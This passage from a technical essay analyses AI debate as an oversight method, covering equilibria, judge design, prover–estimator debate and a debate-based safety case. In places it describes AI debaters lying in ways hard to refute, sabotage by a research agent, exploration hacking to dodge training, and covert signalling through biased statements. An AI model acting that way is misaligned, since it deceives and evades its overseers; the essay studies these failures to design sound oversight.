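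Rewarding the debaters for agreeing doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues also analysed consensus-seeking debate, modelling the judge as seeing only the points on which the debaters agree. Such a judge can't do better than one that sees the whole transcript, and it does worse if the missing disagreements would have changed some verdicts. Suppose Alice finds the bug in 20 of the 30 faulty programs and Bob also finds it in 20, with 10 programs in common and no false alarms. The full transcripts reveal all 30, but the points of agreement reveal only 10, so a judge that sees only those points is right about 80 programs in 100.

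Chen and colleagues rank consensus-seeking debate above competitive debate, and a scheme that rewards informative messages above both. But the ranking compares the best equilibrium of consensus-seeking debate with the worst equilibrium of competitive debate. Consensus-seeking debate has uninformative equilibria too. If both debaters call every program correct, they always agree, and neither can earn more by changing strategy.

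### What a check changes

Now suppose the judge can run the program once, which makes the payoff table depend on whether the program has a bug. If Alice names an input, the judge runs the program on it and answers "bug" only if the output is wrong. If she names none, the judge decides by confidence as before. The table again gives the probability of a "bug" verdict, assuming Alice names a failing input whenever one exists.

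| | Faulty program, Bob calm | Faulty program, Bob confident | Correct program, Bob calm | Correct program, Bob confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice only sounds confident | 70% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Alice names an input | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For a faulty program, Alice names the failing input and always wins. If the program is correct, she would lose by naming an input, so she relies on sounding confident and wins 40% of the time. The judge's accuracy is 72%, barely above the 70% it would get by ignoring the debate. The check adds little accuracy because Alice can decline to use it. If the judge instead answers "no bug" whenever she doesn't name a failing input, she never wins on a correct program, and the judge is always right.

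More generally, let v₁ be the value of the game to Alice when the claim is true and v₀ its value when the claim is false. If the claim is true with probability p, the judge's accuracy is p·v₁ + (1 − p)(1 − v₀). For a claim that is more likely false than true, this beats ignoring the debate only if

p·v₁ > (1 − p)·v₀.

In the example, the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.28 before the judge tightens its rule. If 30% of claims are true, Alice must win more than 7/3 times as often with true claims as with false ones, so it isn't enough for v₁ to be somewhat larger than v₀.

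If the debaters know the truth and the game is exactly zero-sum, the minimax theorem implies that every equilibrium gives the same v₁ and v₀, and therefore the same accuracy. The equilibria are then all informative if the fixed judge has a good rule and an effective check, and all uninformative if it has no check.

The central premise of debate is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Suppose that Bob tries to refute every claim Alice makes, and that the judge accepts 90% of sound refutations and 20% of bogus ones. Alice then wins 80% of debates about faulty programs and 10% of debates about correct ones, so the judge is right 87% of the time. If bogus refutations were as convincing as sound ones, v₁ and v₀ would be equal and the debate would be useless. The premise therefore requires both that Bob can find a sound refutation and that the judge can tell it from a bogus one.

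Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about the ideal case, where the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge can do any computation that takes time polynomial in the length of the question. In a debate of two statements, Alice offers x, Bob replies with y, and the judge computes the winner from the question, x and y. If the claim is that some x wins against every possible y, Alice can always win when it is true and Bob can always win when it is false. Longer debates extend this to every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For all of these problems, v₁ is 1 and v₀ is 0.

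Evidence that only the judge has seen can also serve as a check. A judge that has read one chapter of a book will catch some false claims about that chapter, and debaters who don't know which chapter it read can't tell which lies are safe. If they do know, they can confine their lies to the other chapters.

### Unforgeable evidence

Many debate experiments let the judge verify quotations. In the version Chen and colleagues describe, debaters quote from the source material and a program marks each quotation that matches it exactly. The instructions tell the judge that it may not be able to trust unmarked quotations. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate can beat a single adviser when the judge can't see the source, because it brings evidence from that source to the judge's attention.

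An exact match shows that the quoted words are in the source, but not that they support the argument. If each side can always find a few real quotations that seem to favour it, both will pass the check whether the claim is true or false, so the payoff table will again be the same in either case.

Economists have studied evidence of this kind since the early 1980s. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may withhold them or describe them vaguely, but can't misreport them. Suppose the product's quality is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the buyer buys more when it expects higher quality. If every salesman kept quiet, the buyer would expect 2, so a salesman with quality 3 would prove it. The buyer would then expect an average of 1.5 from those who kept quiet, so a salesman with quality 2 would prove that too. Only a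 salesman with quality 1 would still keep quiet, so the buyer would infer from silence that the quality is 1.

In Milgrom's general proof, the salesman can always disclose everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than full disclosure would. The buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so they can't be too high for some products without being too low for others. They therefore always equal the full-disclosure estimate.

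Unforgeable evidence doesn't remove every uninformative Nash equilibrium. Milgrom describes one in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman makes only empty ones. Milgrom thought this unreasonable and excluded it by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to every possible report, including those the salesman never makes in equilibrium. A fixed judge doesn't choose its response, so this requirement can't exclude the equilibrium there. Whoever writes the judge's rule has to make it sceptical, for example by having the judge conclude that there is no bug if it isn't shown a failing input.

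Scepticism this strong also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the N facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. Similarly, a judge with time for only a few quotations can still learn from them, provided it treats them as the best the debater could find.

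A second debater can make up for a judge's lack of scepticism. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, and generally isn't enough otherwise. But when the parties' interests are opposed enough, the decision maker needs less knowledge and sophistication. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of the logic, all the information comes out if, in every state, some sender wants that state to be known. In a debate, Alice wants the judge to know when the claim is true, and Bob wants the judge to know when it is false. Even a credulous judge will then do well, as long as evidence exists on both sides. In the square-root debate, Bob has no comparable evidence to show, because no single test run proves that a program has no bug.

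How informative a debate is depends partly on whether the debaters' interests are fully opposed. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), the senders run experiments instead of making claims, and zero-sum competition always benefits a single receiver. When the senders' interests are only partly opposed, adding a sender can create an equilibrium that is less informative than every equilibrium without that sender.

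A judge can sometimes learn the truth even when both sides have enough evidence to pass every check. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly raised or lowered productivity. Of 40 historical cases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other. Two economists, one arguing for each side, know all the cases, and each submits four. The politician has time to verify these eight, but can't tell from verification alone which side is right, because each economist can always find four supporting cases.

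However, the economist on the right side can choose from 35,960 sets of four, while the other can choose from only 70. The politician can exploit this by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as a random ranking of all the sets that either economist could submit, and siding with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with more sets is more likely to have the highest-ranked one. On average over random rankings, the wrong side wins only 70 times in 36,030, or about 0.2% of the time.

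If the economists also know each other's cases, a more complex rule does better. The politician randomly highlights about one set in 222 for each side and lets a highlighted set beat any unhighlighted one. For each pair of highlighted sets, the politician picks the winner at random and publishes it beforehand. The right side will have about 162 highlighted sets and the wrong side usually none. If the wrong side has one, the right side very probably has a set that beats it. Heckett and Conitzer prove that some rule of this kind errs at most 0.0035% of the time.

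These results assume that the politician can commit to the rule, can verify whatever the economists submit, and knows roughly how much more evidence the right side will have. Finding the best rule can be difficult, since Heckett and Conitzer show that even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, or as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to verify. If both sides have the same number of arguments regardless of which is right, random rankings don't help.

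### Arguments that neither debater can refute

Theorems about debaters with unlimited computing power leave out a problem that real debaters face. Bob may know that Alice's argument contains an error without being able to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can show that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could take any computer too long to be feasible.

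In a simplified version of their example, Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one range does, but he can only guess which. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten more. After five rounds, the chance that he has picked the range with the factor every time is one in 100,000. If the number were prime, Alice would always win with the same moves. She wins almost equally often with a true claim and a false one, so the debate is nearly uninformative even though the judge can check the final step.

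In prover–estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities for them. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the judge assesses only the last subclaim reached.

Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so hiding the error earns her nothing. She also gets a small initial reward when her answer matches a random draw from Bob's estimate for the original claim. If Bob's estimates are good enough that she can't tell them from the truth, this reward depends on how often she is right.

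The drawback is that honest arguments can lose if they depend on every detail. If Alice's conclusion needs all ten subclaims and she knows that all ten are true, Bob can still defeat it by saying that one is probably false, even though his probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors with probability at most ε in each subclaim change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The argument with ten essential subclaims has ρ = 10. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do has ρ = 4, regardless of the number of studies. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round so that an honest Alice can recover what she lost to a dishonest Bob in earlier rounds.

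The soundness guarantee is a Stackelberg one, in that for any strategy Alice commits to, some Bob with moderately more computation limits her average reward to roughly what she earns from correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct this Bob by repeatedly testing his probabilities against Alice's strategy, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so Bob may fail to catch her on a particular question.

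Their main theorem covers every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice leads, but its conditions are strict. With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, it guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time only if training comes within about 0.0000024 of equilibrium, when the last round alone can be worth up to 1. Alice must also have arguments that she can fully prove and that are stable, and each of these conditions may fail on only about two questions in a million. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the theorem.

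By design, the protocol lets Alice lose when she has no stable argument, even if her claim is true. The debate is then useless for that question, but developers can detect the failure because her average reward falls below a known threshold.

### Making honesty dominant

Li and colleagues kept the stability requirement but removed the need for Bob to tailor his strategy to Alice's. Alice chooses an answer, breaks the question into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, the judge assesses a single subclaim.

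For example, Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and that a majority is enough. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of finding an error. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single error could overturn the result and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he can object that the argument is too sensitive.

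An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins. A dishonest one loses a debate of d levels with probability at least ρ^−d, a factor of 1/ρ for each level, whatever strategy she uses. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1 in 1,024. Repeating the debate about 4,700 times raises Bob's chance of catching her at least once to 99%. Checking every subclaim instead would take more than nine billion judgments if each step had 99 subclaims. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only to answer questions. In this example, any such protocol with a 1% error rate would need at least 1,004 judgments.

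Both protocols treat the judge as an oracle, whose answers to the final subclaims are correct by definition. They reduce how much the judge has to decide, but they don't address the case where it gets those subclaims wrong. Li and colleagues' protocol also needs people to verify that the subclaims, if correct, would settle the original question.

Debaters still have some freedom in what they say when verdicts are correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can keep winning while slightly biasing its statements to convey information about an unrelated matter, and that the amount conveyed can grow with each round.

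### Why a safety case needs every approximate equilibrium

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Their argument has four main steps:

- Training has brought the agent to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
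- In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
- In this setting, the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The second step has to cover every approximate equilibrium because the first doesn't establish which one training has reached. Developers can observe that neither debater is improving much any more. If the game had one equilibrium with honest answers and another with useless ones, they would observe this at either.

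In an exactly zero-sum debate before a fixed judge, informed debaters produce equally accurate verdicts in every exact equilibrium. This need not hold for approximate equilibria. If Alice lies about every question in the protocol of Li and colleagues with ρ = 4 and d = 5, using errors that neither debater can locate, she may win 1,023 of every 1,024 single debates. Honesty would then raise her win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so training that stopped within a tenth of a point of equilibrium could leave her lying about every question.

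Repeating each debate 4,700 times makes the incentive much larger. Suppose each debater's win rate is within one percentage point of what its best reply would achieve. Alice would always win if she were honest, so she loses at most 1% of these repeated contests. Bob could win at least 99% of the contests in which she lies, so his overall win rate is at most one point below that share of the total. She can therefore lie about at most about 2% of the questions.

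Training may also stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either debater but a larger one would. Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For instance, Bob might never attempt the counterarguments that would expose Alice. One test they suggest is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further to see whether her reward falls. They don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and they don't think developers can currently make a strong safety argument along these lines.

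The second step also depends on the judge, which in their plan is a model that simulates human judgment. They expect its random mistakes to average out during training, but not its systematic ones. A judge that sees only the final subclaims might miss, for example, that Alice has used a word in different senses in different parts of her argument. If the judge reliably accepts some kind of false subclaim, Alice can use such subclaims to argue for false conclusions and win as often as she does when arguing for true ones. Further training of the debaters won't make the judge's verdicts on those questions more accurate.

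## What changes when the judge learns alongside the debaters?

Suppose a fixed judge runs any input that Alice names and answers "bug" only if the output is wrong. It will reward her the first time she names a failing input. A learned judge might not, because it learns how to respond to failing inputs only from debates that contain them.

### How an ignoring judge sustains itself

Suppose Alice says "this program has a bug" about every square-root program without naming an input, and Bob calls them all correct. A judge trained on the true answers learns to say "no bug" every time, which is right for the 70% of programs that have no bug. If Alice then tries naming a failing input and the judge doesn't run it, she loses as usual and has no reason to name another. The judge therefore never sees enough named inputs to learn that running them improves its accuracy.

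This is a babbling equilibrium, even though an effective check is available. It survives because the judge decides whether to use the check, so the payoffs still depend only on the verdict and the truth. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the general rule that if messages don't affect payoffs, every equilibrium of the game without messages remains an equilibrium when players can send messages, with listeners ignoring them. The minimax theorem implied that all equilibria were equally accurate when the judge was fixed, but it no longer applies because a learned judge is a third player with its own payoff.

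*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes a wider class of stable outcomes. Each player gives its best reply to what it believes about the others, but those beliefs need to be correct only about play that actually occurs. For example, the judge might believe that any input Alice named would be chosen at random. If she never names one, no debate will contradict this belief.

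If running inputs carries no penalty, a judge that runs every input Alice names does at least as well as one that runs none, whatever Alice's strategy, and sometimes better. A game theorist could rule out the judge that ignores her on those grounds. But training adjusts a judge only on debates that take place, and even a small penalty can make ignoring her the better choice. Suppose Alice names an input in every debate, and running it carries a penalty worth 0.01 of a correct verdict. After subtracting the penalty, a judge that runs her inputs scores higher than one that ignores them only if she names a failing input for more than one in 30 of the faulty programs.

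Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar point about agents that share a goal and have to invent a language. Babbling can be stable even though any slight use of the channel would give the other agent something to learn from. If the listener has a single best action without messages, it should keep taking that action when messages are only slightly informative. Agents usually start out sending nearly random messages, and rewards for random exploration, which are common in reinforcement learning, help keep the messages that way. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the listener can't learn from random messages and the speaker can't learn unless the listener responds to them.

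A learned judge can even penalise better evidence. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) studied a pair of networks in which one selects part of an input and the other predicts the answer from that part alone. The selected part is always genuine, and both networks are trained to make the prediction accurate. But if the selector starts out choosing a poor part, the predictor adapts to it and makes large errors when given a better one. Switching to the better part then makes the selector do worse, so the pair stays stuck. Genuine evidence and a shared goal are therefore not enough to prevent a bad equilibrium when the judge is also learning.

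### An expert, a quack and a judge with a noisy signal

Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, analysed a game in which the judge has some information of its own. They don't model how the judge is trained, but they assume it gives its best reply, as a learned judge does if training succeeds.

In Hörner and Onuchic's model, two speakers each want the judge to pick them. One is an expert who knows the state, a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The other is a quack who knows nothing about it. The speakers know which of them is the expert, but the judge thinks each is equally likely to be. Both speakers name a number at the same time, and the judge earns 1 for picking the expert. The main application is a person comparing answers from two chatbots, only one of which has access to the information needed.

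The judge also sees a private signal, equal to the state plus an error drawn uniformly from −e to e. If e = 0.5 and the signal is 0.3, the state must be between −0.2 and 0.8, so the judge can rule out a speaker's claim that it is −0.6. The signal alone can't rule out false claims within that range.

The game still has a babbling equilibrium. If both speakers name random numbers, the signal doesn't help the judge tell them apart, so the judge picks one at random and is right half the time. The expert then gains nothing by telling the truth. Milgrom excluded an equilibrium of this kind by requiring sensible responses to reports that the sender never makes, but that requirement wouldn't work here, because random speakers can name any number.

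In another equilibrium, the expert tells the truth and the quack names a random number between −1 and 1. Whenever the judge can rule out the quack's number, it knows who the expert is and learns the exact state. The probability of this is

1 − e + e²/3,

or 58.3% when e = 0.5. In the other 41.7% of cases, both numbers fit the signal and are equally likely to be true, so the judge is right half the time whichever it picks. Overall, it picks the expert 79.2% of the time.

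When both speakers' numbers fit the signal, how the judge chooses between them doesn't affect its own accuracy, given these strategies, but it does affect the quack's chance of winning. The number 0 fits the signal half the time, and 1 fits a quarter of the time. If the judge tossed a coin whenever both speakers' numbers fitted, the quack would win 25% of the time by saying 0 and 12.5% by saying 1, so it would always say 0. The judge therefore has to favour more extreme numbers to keep the quack willing to name them. In this equilibrium, a quack who says 1 wins 83% of the time when 1 fits, and a quack who says 0 wins 42% of the time when 0 fits, so it wins 20.8% of the time overall with either number.

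Hörner and Onuchic proved that favouring extreme numbers doesn't give the expert a reason to exaggerate. The advantage only makes up for the risk that an extreme number won't fit, as judged by someone who doesn't know the state. The expert already knows a number that is certain to fit, and would lose by replacing it with a more extreme one.

The truth-telling equilibrium gives the judge as much as it could get by committing to a rule in advance. Once the expert tells the truth, the judge is right exactly when the quack loses, so the two are playing a zero-sum game, where commitment doesn't help. Hörner and Onuchic also showed that no debate between the two speakers, however elaborate, would do better. These results assume the judge has to pick one of the speakers. If it could reject both and commit to a rule for doing so, it could always find out who the expert is, because both speakers know.

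Commitment can still help by removing the worse equilibria. Suppose the judge always chooses the speaker whose number fits its signal, and tosses a coin if both or neither fit. Each speaker then does best by maximising the chance that its own number fits, whatever the other does. The expert tells the truth, the quack always says 0, and the judge is right 75% of the time. This is less often than in the truth-telling equilibrium, but babbling is no longer an equilibrium.

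If the judge were instead fixed at Hörner and Onuchic's rule, the two speakers would be playing a zero-sum game. In one equilibrium of that game, the expert tells the truth and the quack reports random numbers. By the minimax theorem, the judge is right 79.2% of the time in every equilibrium.

| Judge (e = 0.5) | Expert says | Quack says | Judge picks the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, babbling | A random number | A random number | 50% |
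| Learned, partly informative | Only whether the state is positive or negative | "Positive" or "negative" at random | 69% |
| Learned, truth-telling | The state | A random number | 79% |
| Fixed, with coin tosses | The state | 0 | 75% |
| Fixed at Hörner and Onuchic's rule | The state | A random number | 79% |

A learned judge would soon stop tossing coins. If the quack always said 0, the judge would learn that a speaker who says exactly 0 is almost certainly the quack. The quack would then have to vary its answers, and the judge would learn to distrust whichever numbers it still used too often. This pushes both towards the truth-telling equilibrium, but they could also overshoot it and keep cycling. At equilibrium, the judge is indifferent between two numbers that both fit, so training for accuracy gives it no direct reason to favour the extreme one by exactly the amount the equilibrium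 requires.

The expert also needs to know more than the quack. When both have imperfect information, truth-telling remains an equilibrium if the quack's information is a garbled version of the expert's and a technical condition holds. Hörner and Onuchic's argument no longer applies if each has its own independent noisy information. The model also does not describe a debate between two copies of one AI system, because neither copy knows more than the other.

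### Fixed and learned judges compared

The following table assumes that both debaters know the answer, want opposite verdicts and are free to send messages that tell the judge nothing.

| | No check | Check available |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge | Every equilibrium is uninformative. Verdicts can be less accurate than with no debate. | All equilibria are equally accurate. They are informative if the judge's rule makes good use of the check, and uninformative otherwise. |
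| Learned judge | Every equilibrium is uninformative. Verdicts are as accurate as with no debate. | An uninformative equilibrium exists. An informative one also exists if the check is decisive, and can exist if it is noisy. |

Without a check, learning protects the judge from persuasion but doesn't make the debate useful. Confident debaters reduced the judge's accuracy from 70% to 54%. If that judge were trained on the true answers, it would learn that confidence doesn't indicate which debater is right, and its accuracy would return to 70%.

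When the judge has a check, learning can improve a poor rule. The judge that was right 72% of the time could be trained on the true answers. It would learn to say "no bug" whenever Alice named no input, and would then always be right. If it had started training on debates in which Alice named no inputs, its accuracy could have stayed at 70%.

Developers can also keep only part of the judge fixed. A script could run the program on any input that Alice names and return the verdict "bug" if the output is wrong, and a learned judge could decide the remaining debates. If the learned judge always answered "no bug", Alice would still win on all 30 faulty programs by naming failing inputs, so babbling would no longer be an equilibrium.

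### Trust early and late in training

An accurate judge has good reason to distrust untrained debaters. In the debate about counting primes, the judge's final test exposes a wrong total from Alice only if Bob picks a half with a wrong count in every one of the 64 rounds. If he picks correctly 90% of the time, he succeeds in all 64 rounds with probability 0.9^64, or about 0.1%, so about 99.9% of Alice's wrong totals pass the test.

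If only 30% of Alice's totals are right at this stage of training, a passed test raises the probability that her total is right to only 30.02%. A judge trained for accuracy therefore rejects her total whether it passes or fails the test. Bob wins every debate however well he plays, and Alice loses even when her total is right, so neither has a reason to improve. Bob would have to pick correctly more than 99.1% of the time before the judge started accepting totals that pass.

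A fixed judge that accepts every passing total would be wrong about 70% of the time at this stage, but it would give Bob a reason to improve. If he picked correctly 91% of the time instead of 90%, his chance of exposing a wrong total would double, from 0.12% to 0.24%. The incentive is still weak, but starting with shorter debates would strengthen it. A range of 16 numbers takes only four halvings, and even a judge trained for accuracy would start to accept passing totals once Bob picked correctly 87% of the time.

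Developers can also instruct human judges to assume that the debaters could have defended any unchallenged statement. This assumption is false early in training, but judges who make it reward the debaters for the kind of argument the developers want them to learn. A judge trained on the true answers would soon stop making this assumption.

The judge could also give a probability instead of a yes or no, so that even weak evidence would change the debaters' rewards a little. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (*The Algorithmic Advantage*, 2026) found that learning can escape babbling under similar conditions. In their version of Crawford and Sobel's game, the sender learns by trial and error, while the receiver can choose any number as its action and always gives its best reply to the sender's current strategy. If the two have the same interests, every stable outcome of learning is informative,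 even when the sender starts out babbling. In their baseline case, these outcomes achieve at least 98% of the possible gain from communication.

When the sender wanted a higher action than the receiver did, learning had no stable outcome. In simulations, the sender kept exaggerating and the receiver kept adjusting, but the messages remained informative. Both did better than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game. Neither case covers a debater that wants the same verdict regardless of the truth.

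In *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, Clark and Fudenberg considered receivers who believe a sender's claim about itself until they have seen it turn out to be a lie, and who learn the truth after every encounter. In games where senders can also take actions that lower their own payoffs, this initial trust rules out some equilibria that standard refinements allow. But such trust can't last when the sender always wants acceptance and can offer only words as evidence.

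Late in training, the judge may trust a debater too much. Suppose Alice now answers 99% of questions correctly and Bob objects to every answer. As in an earlier example, the judge finds 90% of sound refutations convincing and 20% of bogus ones. When Bob's refutation is convincing, the chance that Alice is wrong is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4%.

The judge is therefore most accurate if it always sides with Alice, which leaves her no incentive to be right. If her accuracy slips, the judge won't start siding with Bob until more than 18% of her answers are wrong. A fixed judge that sided with Bob whenever his refutation was convincing would be right only 80% of the time, compared with 99% for one that always sides with Alice. But under the fixed judge, Alice would win 80% of the time with right answers and 10% with wrong ones, so she would have a strong reason to answer correctly.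 The rule that gives the most accurate verdicts can therefore be a poor rule for training debaters.

### Where the judge's training signal comes from

The learned judge discussed so far is trained on true answers, as Anil and colleagues trained their verifier. A babbling equilibrium can survive this training, but the training doesn't penalise a judge for moving away from it. Once enough failing inputs appear in the debates, a judge that runs those inputs scores higher than one that doesn't.

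However, developers have true answers only for questions they can already settle. On harder questions, the judge has to apply the rule it learned from the settled ones. If the debaters keep training on the harder questions while the judge gets no new labels, they are training against a fixed judge and can learn to exploit its mistakes.

The judge can be trained to predict human verdicts instead of true answers. It won't learn to ignore debates as long as the people it imitates respond to what they read. But if those people respond to confidence, the judge will learn to do the same, and the outcome will be much the same as with a fixed human judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that human labels are expensive and that developers usually collect them in advance, so they may not reflect how the model being trained now behaves. For example, a judge trained only on verdicts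 from empty debates would not learn how people respond to checkable arguments.

Lechner and colleagues studied how much debaters can learn from a fixed judge's verdicts alone, without knowing the judge's rule or seeing the true answers. In one example, Alice proposes an answer to a yes-or-no question and sends one of two certificates. If she sends the genuine certificate, the judge announces the true answer regardless of Bob's reply. If she sends the other, the judge announces Bob's answer. Alice starts with a random answer and certificate and tries another combination only when she loses.

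If Bob always agrees with Alice, there is a one-in-four chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the useless certificate, wins every round and never changes. Bob could win those rounds by disagreeing, and if he always disagrees, Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before she finds the right combination. But if he is trained only to minimise his worst-case losses, he has no reason to disagree, because in the worst case Alice has the genuine certificate and he loses whatever he says. Debaters can therefore fail to learn the right answer even when the judge is fixed and has a perfect check, if one of them has the wrong training objective.

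A single wrong verdict can also lead the debaters to make more than one mistake. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if every verdict is correct, however long training lasts. If k verdicts are wrong on average, the debaters can make at least 1.5k mistakes. In harder cases, where they might make up to d mistakes even with correct verdicts, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. By contrast, when a model learns from labelled answers in standard settings of this kind, its error rate eventually approaches the share of wrong labels.

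A judge can also learn from agreement with other models, which requires no correct answers or human feedback, but this can make babbling harder to leave. Suppose developers reward two judges for giving the same verdict, and the first always answers "no bug". The second can match it every time by also always answering "no bug". If the second judge instead ran failing inputs and judged every program correctly, it would match the first only on the 70% of programs that have no bug, so becoming more accurate would reduce its reward.

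*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that agents rewarded for agreement can drift into this kind of equilibrium even if they start out reporting honestly. In its example, graders read the same essay and each forms a numerical impression of its quality. An impression combines the essay's quality with the grader's own error, and both vary around zero to the same extent. The teacher asks graders to report "high" if their impression is above 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should say "high", but there is only a 48% chance that another grader's impression is above 0.1, so "low" is more likely to match. As graders near the threshold switch to "low", the effective threshold rises, perhaps to 0.13 and then 0.16, which gives more graders a reason to switch, until everyone reports "low" about every essay.

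More elaborate agreement rewards can make such outcomes less attractive. One method that Frongillo and colleagues analysed subtracts a penalty based on how often the graders' reports would match across unrelated tasks. Under some conditions, this makes the uninformative equilibria unstable. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proved that, under its scheme for training language models, honest reporting is an equilibrium that gives every participant at least as much reward as any other equilibrium. The other equilibria remain, however, so training could still end up in one of them. The reward in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) is the same for the truth and for a consistent relabelling of it. A judge that said "bug" about every correct program and "no bug" about every faulty one would get the same reward as one that was always right. Its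 verdicts would be just as informative, but developers would need some true answers to know that they had to reverse them.

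## Which order of moves rules out uninformative equilibria?

In the square-root game, babbling disappears when the verifier commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues checked every possible order of moves for one prover and one verifier and found that only two guarantee a reliable outcome. In both, the verifier commits to its strategy first, before it knows which question it will face.

### Losses and orders

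The game has three events: the prover picks a strategy, the verifier picks a strategy, and a random instance (a question and its right answer) is revealed. Each player picks a strategy by fixing the weights of its network. The order of these events can vary, but the prover's message always reaches the verifier before the verdict.

Write x for the instance, y for its right answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and z for the prover's message. The verifier gives each answer a probability, written p_v. Each player tries to minimise its own average loss:

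L_v = E[−log p_v(y | x, z)] for the verifier,

L_p = E[−log p_v(1 | x, z)] for the prover.

The losses are in bits, using base-2 logarithms. The verifier's loss depends on the probability it assigns to the right answer, and the prover's loss depends on the probability the verifier assigns to "yes". Each loss is 0 bits at a probability of 100%, 1 bit at 50%, and 6.64 bits at 1%. The two losses are therefore equal whenever "yes" is right.

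Anil and colleagues let the verifier mix several fixed rules, each of which maps an instance and a message to yes or no. They assume that at least one of these rules is perfectly complete and sound. The table gives their results for the eight orders.

| Order | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Nothing |
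| Prover and verifier together, then instance | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, then prover and verifier together | No | Trivial verifier |

In the last four orders, the verifier picks its strategy after the instance is revealed. Always answering "bug" gets a perfect score if the instance is a faulty program, as does always answering "no bug" if the program is correct. Neither strategy needs a message from the prover, and neither can tell whether the next program has a bug. Developers would get this result if they fitted a new verifier to each labelled question. Checking proofs would score equally well, but the verifier would get no extra reward for it.

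### Who should lead

Anil and colleagues use a small example, restated here in terms of programs, to show what happens when the prover leads. Half the programs have a bug, and the verifier can't see the code. The prover can send 0, 1 or 2, but it can't send 1 for a correct program, so a 1 works like a failing input. The prover either reveals, sending 1 for every faulty program and 0 for every correct one, or conceals, always sending 2. The verifier mixes three rules: answer "bug" only after a 1, always answer "bug", and always answer "no bug".

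If the verifier is certain that a program is correct, it gives "bug" a probability of zero, and the prover's loss is −log 0, which is infinite. Under the checking rule, this happens whether the prover reveals or conceals, so its average losses from the two choices can't be compared. To keep the losses finite, we assume that the verifier gives every answer a probability between 1% and 99%.

A prover that moves first will conceal, because revealing gives it a higher average loss. If it reveals, the verifier's best reply is to assign "bug" a probability of 99% after a 1 and 1% after a 0. The prover's loss is then 0.01 bits on faulty programs and 6.64 on correct ones, or 3.33 on average. If it conceals, the verifier's best reply is 50% for every program, and the prover's loss is 1 bit.

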